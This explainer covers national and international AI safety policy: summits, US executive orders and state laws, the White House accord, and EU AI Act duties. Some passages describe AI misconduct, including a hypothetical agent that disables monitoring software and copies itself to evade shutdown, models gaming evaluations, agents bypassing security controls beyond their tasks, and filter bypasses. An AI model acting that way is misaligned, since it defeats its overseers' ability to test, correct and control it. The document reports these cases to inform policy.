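# National AI Safety Policy and International Coordination on Catastrophic Risk

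## What do national AI safety policy and international catastrophic risk frameworks cover?

National AI safety policy consists of the laws, agency rules, testing programmes and company agreements that a government uses to try to stop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing large-scale harm. International catastrophic risk frameworks are the treaties, declarations, organisations and diplomatic channels that governments use to deal with dangers no country can contain alone. Such frameworks have existed for decades for nuclear weapons, pandemics, and biological and chemical weapons. Governments began to develop one for AI in November 2023, when they met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit. National policy and international frameworks belong together because companies in a few countries build the most capable models, while people in nearly every country use them or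 are affected by them.

### Frontier AI, catastrophe and existential risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. An agent uses such a model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, with tools such as a web browser and with little human oversight. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of model size or computing power. That works for a scientific survey, but a regulator needs a definite cutoff to tell a particular company whether a rule applies to it.

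Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes mass death or damage on a national or global scale, and laws that use the term set their own numerical thresholds. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three existential outcomes: every human dies, civilisation collapses beyond any hope of a viable recovery, or people survive, perhaps in material comfort, but permanently lose any realistic way to influence where civilisation goes. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Showing that AI could end humanity therefore requires evidence that it could cause severe disruption and an explanation of why survival and recovery would fail.

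Official and expert documents do not all categorise AI risks in the same way. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the category "catastrophic and existential risks" mainly for loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They list criminal misuse and failures in critical systems separately. An AI-assisted biological attack could therefore be a central example of catastrophic risk in one country's paper but fall outside that category in another's.

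### How a disaster could happen

Deliberate misuse is the easiest kind of catastrophic risk to picture. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a network intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decision points. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites the case as part of a growing record of real attacks. The same method used against a power grid or a hospital network could do damage on a national scale.

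In biology, the worry is that an attacker with little laboratory training could ask a model for help with problems such as a culture that keeps failing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The study measured only advice, and making a weapon also requires equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Experts disagree about how much these requirements still hinder attackers. This is hard to test because a realistic experiment could break the law or spread dangerous knowledge, so researchers mostly use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A group could seek similar help to produce a chemical weapon. Researchers have bypassed models' filters by asking about lesser-known chemical agents or using alternative names, and evaluators have given chemistry less attention than biology.

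Critical systems can fail without being attacked. Suppose electricity companies in several regions use AI agents from different vendors to balance supply and demand, and the agents all run on the same underlying model. A freak storm produces readings unlike anything in the model's training data, and every agent makes the same mistake within the hour. Bengio and colleagues call this correlated failure and note that evidence of it in deployed multi-agent systems is still limited.

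Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, a research agent trained to score highly on assigned tasks might find that monitoring software blocks a shortcut, disable the software, and copy itself to outside servers where a shutdown order will not reach it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour without any malevolent intention. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. They also use a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escapes but is shut down by engineers a few days later meets only the broader definition.

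Experts disagree sharply about how likely the severe version is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, named concentration of power as a further danger alongside misuse and loss of control when he briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026.

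### Why borders matter

The government of the country where a company trains an AI model has the most power over that model. The engineers, the records and the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) are all on its territory, and it can demand tests before anyone outside the company gets access to the model. Few countries are ever in this position, because training a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

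The company then rents a data centre in country B and runs the model there. B's government can inspect the building and order the operator to keep logs or switch off the servers. But it may know nothing about how the company trained the model or what the tests found.

A hospital in country C sends queries to the model over the internet. C can fine the company's local subsidiary, forbid public bodies from buying the service, or block it. But C cannot examine the model unless the company or another government lets it. A ban at home also doesn't protect C's hospitals from an attacker abroad who uses the same model against them.

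While only the company holds a model's weights, it can correct a flaw for all users at once or suspend an account. It loses this control if it releases the weights for download. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, but Bengio and colleagues explain that motivated users will have stored others and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The company would also lose control if someone stole the weights. Based on evidence from late 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

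When Country A allows a release, it is in practice deciding for every country. Many governments would still want A to allow it, because open weights let researchers with small budgets study a model, adapt it to minority languages and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data abroad. For this reason, a simple ban on release has little support except among the people most worried about misuse, and countries that agree about the danger may still disagree about how to address it.

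In November 2026, nine governments accepted that "frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". France's Élysée published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

### What governments can use, and how strongly it binds

| Instrument | Who makes it | What follows a breach | Example |
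|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The penalties in the statute, which courts can enforce | California's Senate Bill 53, on transparency in frontier AI |
| Regulation | A ministry or agency, under powers from a statute | Legal penalties, provided the agency stayed within its powers | China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services |
| Treaty | Governments, which then ratify it | Protest, countermeasures or a tribunal, if the treaty provides for one | Biological Weapons Convention |
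| Technical standard | A standards body | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often together with a government | Public criticism and loss of trust | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 |
| Declaration | Governments, sometimes with companies | Diplomatic embarrassment | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |

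The categories overlap. The EU AI Act is a "regulation", which in the European Union means a full legislative act that applies directly in every member state. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. Standards gain force in a similar way. A statute requires adequate testing, a standards body defines "adequate", and a court then looks to the standard.

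Voluntary commitments have the advantage of speed, since a developer can finish a new model in months while a statute or treaty usually takes years. In the United States, the White House and several leading AI companies have released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves other questions open. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept some kinds of earlier commitments much better than others.

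A treaty becomes domestic law in stages. Negotiators agree on a text and governments sign it, but signing usually signals only an intention to ratify. Ratification, the formal act of consent, binds the state. Whether the treaty also binds a company inside that state depends on the constitution. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no force in the courts until Parliament passes an Act to implement it. In France and the Netherlands, sufficiently precise treaty provisions can apply directly after ratification and publication. In the United States, the Senate must first consent by a two-thirds vote. Courts then apply some treaties directly, while others require legislation from Congress, which can take years. The United States ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but Congress did not pass the criminal statute that implements it until 1990.

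Declarations don't go through this sequence, because they give governments nothing to ratify, legislatures nothing to implement and judges no rule to apply. This is true even when the wording is firm. The Paris text has its signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", yet it contains no ratification clause, penalty or tribunal. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that enforcement remained unclear and that neither the United States nor China had signed. Declarations can still have lasting results. The International AI Safety Report exists because leaders at Bletchley asked for it, and it has given officials in rival countries a common vocabulary.

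### The working tools

Most AI safety policy, binding or not, relies on the same four tools.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of expert questions about pathogens or a simulated computer network for the model to break into. Companies and governments rely on the results when making decisions about a model's release. A clean result shows only that the testers found nothing concerning in the time and with the access they had.

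Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train falls by default into the most strictly supervised class. Training compute is becoming a less reliable proxy for danger, since developers now get more of their improvements from refining models after the initial training and from using extra computing power when the models run.

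A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the "Critical" level until specified safeguards are in place. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow them.

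An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute. These institutes give governments their own technical staff, so ministers do not have to rely entirely on what developers tell them. However, the institutes often still need developers' cooperation to access unreleased models.

### Why governments now treat the risk as practical

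Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with additional safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic said they lacked definitive evidence of dangerous capability but could not rule it out, so their own tests could no longer show that the models were safe.

The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a severe loss of control. In 2026, agents bypassed security controls and reached real-world systems outside their assigned tasks, which cast some doubt on that judgement.

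If AI does more of the work of building its successors, governments will have less time to examine each one. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports Anthropic's statement that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, volume of code is a poor measure of scientific progress, and no developer has achieved fully autonomous self-improvement.

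On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that AI developing itself without human intervention looked closer than it had only months earlier, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

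Preparation for AI risks lags behind concern about them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that most were fairly well supplied with institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because governments may keep some arrangements secret.

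### Chronology

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- August 2024: entry into force of the EU AI Act
- September 2024: opening for signature of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI
- January 2025: first International AI Safety Report
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- July 2025: EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- September 2025: signing of California's Senate Bill 53
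- February 2026: second International AI Safety Report; India AI Impact Summit
- September 2026: Call for Control of Frontier AI Models; UN Security Council high-level meeting on AI
- By mid-October 2026: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, United States
- 9 November 2026: Paris Call for AI safety and security
- 30 November 2026: British proposal for a Manchester Charter

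## How does the United States govern frontier AI risk?

Most of the leading developers of frontier AI are based in the United States, but Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for them. The federal government relies on an executive order, a testing centre, a short accord with six companies and a temporary task force, and developers' participation in almost all of this is voluntary. Most rules that courts can enforce come from state legislatures. California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier safety law, but the Trump administration and some members of Congress want to replace these laws with one national rule.

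### Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day review

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after declining to sign an earlier version. PBS reports that he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Most of the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending computer systems against attack, but one section sets up a review of frontier models before release.

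A developer training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model". Officials then run classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as the operators of power grids or hospitals, receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get similar tools.

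The developer can decline at any step. The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A government tester who found something alarming on day 29 could warn the company and other agencies, but the order gives the tester no power to stop the release.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might not take part, the agencies might define "covered" too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short. The review would also exclude a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities.

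Companies may still find it hard to refuse early access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials could use it to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The government also has compulsory powers under other laws. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models. The law firm Skadden's briefing *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

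The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share newly found software flaws and decide which to patch first. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government already had an office that tested unreleased models. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026, news reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

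CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial systems. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weakened or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing them. Some agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

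These arrangements depend on the developer's consent, and CAISI describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for the public to see the test results. A foreign government, or an American hospital choosing a model, may therefore know that CAISI tested a model without knowing what CAISI found.

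Money and staffing are weak points. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. A June 2026 draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking the post in April 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while the administration looked for a successor. In October, CNA relayed a report in *The Information*, a technology news site, that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

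Executive Order 14409 had already put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered, in consultation with the Commerce Department. This arrangement may suit cyber risk, where the NSA has deep expertise, but it is less clearly suited to biological and chemical misuse, which the centre also studies.

### What six companies promised in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint document. Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

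The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives the wording of the four "layers" that each company agreed to put in place:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems
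- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors

This closely resembles how a listed American company controls its accounts, with internal checks, an outside auditor and an audit committee. In accounting, though, a public board inspects the auditors, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. Under the Accord, a company hires its own auditor, no public body decides who is qualified, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

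The signatories have since accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met with the administration on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. These dates make the promises easier to check, since an outsider can at least ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

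No one can legally force a company to keep the promise it made in the accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the document creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A signatory could drop its audit without breaking any law. If it then told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could try to treat the claim as deceptive under ordinary consumer law, but that would not restore the audit.

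The text leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interprets it as a decision to stay with self-regulation for now.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force to work out what the federal government should do about advanced AI. Its name follows a September order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for now, so the new label does not change which systems the law covers.

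Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force is to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

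The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, the members also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

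By early December 2026 the Force had not published any recommendations. It may need more time, since its charter allows the work to be extended or handed to another body.

As part of the Force's work, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government about breaches and other incidents. In October, after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. No statute backs that warning. Cybernews reports that the charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response to incidents "under existing authorities", which suggests that only Congress could create a new legal duty to report.

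### Federal bills

The main proposal in Congress began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out its terms. The largest frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework, disclose the results of risk assessments before each release, and hire licensed independent auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Companies could owe up to $1 million per day for each violation.

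The draft treats a risk as catastrophic if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack, or took harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight. This threshold is much lower than the everyday sense of "catastrophe" implies, so a company would have to plan for an attack that killed 60 people. A low threshold is sensible for a safety law because the same precautions may also prevent an attack that kills thousands.

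Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills so that different committees could work on them. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Its cosponsors include Trahan and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which increase with the developer's size and include model cards (public summaries of a model's abilities and limits), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

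*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bills sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 must start again.

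Democrats and Republicans already agree to some extent. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and third-party auditing. It is harder to agree on what happens to state laws.

Congress has also considered incident reporting as a separate issue. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have required NIST to add AI flaws to the national database of software vulnerabilities and to look into a voluntary reporting process. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents.

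### What the states require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, when it considers a risk too high, and how it protects its model weights from theft. If a company promises to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons and then skips the test, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the law doesn't say how strict the framework must be, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

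Outsiders would rarely know that a developer had skipped a test, so SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee responsible for addressing safety risks who reports a serious danger to the authorities, and a large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These protections could reveal hidden problems if the employee understands the danger and is willing to take a personal risk.

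New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses a similar disclosure model but adds a specialised supervisor. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers. The office may be more likely than a general prosecutor to notice a weak framework, because it will read such documents regularly.

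Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, so someone outside the company will compare what it promised with what it did. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may be lenient in order to be hired again, a problem that accounting regulators know well.

Two California proposals address the supply of trustworthy auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to assess AI models, and would have given developers with a certificate from one of these bodies a defence in lawsuits over harm. This would reward developers for accepting scrutiny, but might make it harder for an injured person to win compensation if the assessors had missed something. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol in a state registry before carrying out audits required by law, and would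 have let the public report misconduct through the registry. Such a registry can exclude dishonest auditors but does little to show which auditors are technically good.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Title I of the June draft would preempt state laws on how companies build AI models. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would remain. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

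A national rule makes most sense for a product that a company builds once and sells everywhere. A developer cannot easily train one version of a model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for the other 49, whose voters had no say. State officials also lack the classified information that the NSA uses to judge cyber capabilities. MeriTalk reported a warning from Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also calls compliance with varying state laws inconsistent and costly.

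Defenders of state action reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that state lawmakers "have proven to be a backstop for tech accountability". The patchwork argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general, because only three states have frontier safety laws, and those of California and New York overlap heavily. Critics of the draft also consider the building stage, which it would stop states from regulating, the most important for safety. A model's weights could be stolen, or the model could escape from a test, before it goes on sale.

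Both sides could accept a federal law that is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. The June draft comes fairly close, since its twice-yearly audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois. But the audit duties would expire after three years, along with the freeze on state laws, and states would have to rebuild their own rules if Congress did nothing. Preempting state laws without imposing federal duties would be much harder to defend. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

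The administration then tried to act without Congress. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) records that Trump signed an order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, because the Constitution gives that effect to federal laws, treaties and valid agency rules, so the order puts pressure on states instead. According to Digital Policy Alert, it ties some federal broadband funding to a state's AI laws, asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and asks the FTC to issue a statement on preemption. The order also led to a Justice Department task force for suing states.

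In June 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the effort was stalled in the courts and that Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue over the funding condition. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Executive Order 14409 does not mention preemption. In November, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the earlier group's work and coordinates the department's civil suits on AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

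The state frontier laws therefore stand unless Congress displaces them or a court strikes them down. The Justice Department can argue that the laws burden interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023 by rejecting a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Most of the farms affected by that ban were in other states.

### What foreign governments can rely on

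The president represents the United States abroad and can sign a declaration or an executive agreement without a vote in Congress, but can't promise more than federal law allows. If the United States and the United Kingdom agreed that every frontier model would undergo a joint test before release, no general statute would let the US government compel an unwilling American developer to take part. The government would need the company's consent, a new law, or a creative use of export controls. CAISI can agree on testing methods with its foreign counterparts, but it also has no general statute for compelling developers to participate.

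California can impose duties on developers in its jurisdiction, but the Constitution bars states from making treaties. A foreign regulator can read the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires developers to publish and can exchange views with California officials, but it can't get a binding promise from them that the law will stay the same.

American commitments also differ in how easily a new administration can end them:

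| Commitment | Who makes it | What a new administration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | Withdraw as the terms allow; past presidents have done so without a Senate vote |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Enforce it weakly, or ask Congress to repeal it |
| Executive order | The president | Revoke it with a signature |
| Testing agreement | The Commerce Department and a developer | Renegotiate it or let it lapse |
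| White House Accord | Company leaders and the president | Stop asking companies about it |
| State law | A state legislature and governor | Sue the state, or ask Congress to preempt the law |

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which was less than 15 months old. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share test results with the government. The testing institute continued under the new administration, but with a new name and purpose. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of the consortium of companies and universities that advises it, but kept some of the old work. Technical cooperation between specialists may therefore outlast the policy that created it, though a partner institute can't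 count on that.

The United States signed the non-binding New Delhi declaration in February 2026 alongside the European Union and China, according to MeriTalk. It has also asked its partners to sign a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, and in June the State Department published the names of nearly three dozen countries that had signed. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government that signed it and also wants mandatory testing of frontier models may have to explain to Washington how such testing is consistent with that commitment.

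## What does the European Union require of the most capable models?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties come from the EU AI Act and apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. They took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Developers do not need a licence or the Commission's approval to release a model. By early December 2026 the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions under the Act but had not opened a formal proceeding or imposed a fine.

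### A developer's duties under the Act

An American company planning to train a model for sale in Europe must first work out whether it will count as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of such models. The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Unlike the American draft bill, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it can cover mass manipulation of voters as well as a biological attack.

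The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a model can enter this class. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Article 51 presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because of its number of users. The FAQ adds that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

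Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the company can argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk and stays on a list that the Commission must publish.

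The European Union's *Article 55* sets out the main safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), so the developer must protect the servers as well as the model's weights.

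Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the further requirements of Articles 53 and 54: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data and, for a foreign developer, a representative in the EU. Free open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless they pose systemic risk, so the developer of a frontier open-weight model has the same duties as its closed competitors.

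### How the Code of Practice fills in the details

Article 55 leaves much undefined, including how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, supplies a method. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter begins by identifying risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks its particular model might create. For each risk, it writes scenarios concrete enough to test, which for cyber offence might include a criminal of ordinary skill using the model to break into a hospital network.

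The company then defines risk tiers, usually in terms of what the model can do. A lower tier might describe a model that finds flaws in poorly protected systems, while a higher tier might describe one that breaks into a well-defended network unaided. The company states which tiers it will accept and how much margin it leaves for errors in its tests. If the results show an unacceptable risk, it must add safeguards, restrict the model, or withhold it, then reassess the risk.

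The company records this work in two documents. The safety framework sets out its general policy, including its tiers and who is responsible for each risk. In the model report, the company applies the policy to one model and uses test results to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model reaches the EU market, but the public may see only a summary.

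Each developer chooses its own acceptable level of risk, so a company could set it high, as it could under California's SB 53. But in the EU, the AI Office can read the company's full reasoning and decide that it doesn't satisfy Article 55.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless a company's model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called outside testing of very capable models an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't say that an outsider must do them. A company that hasn't signed the Code could contest her reading.

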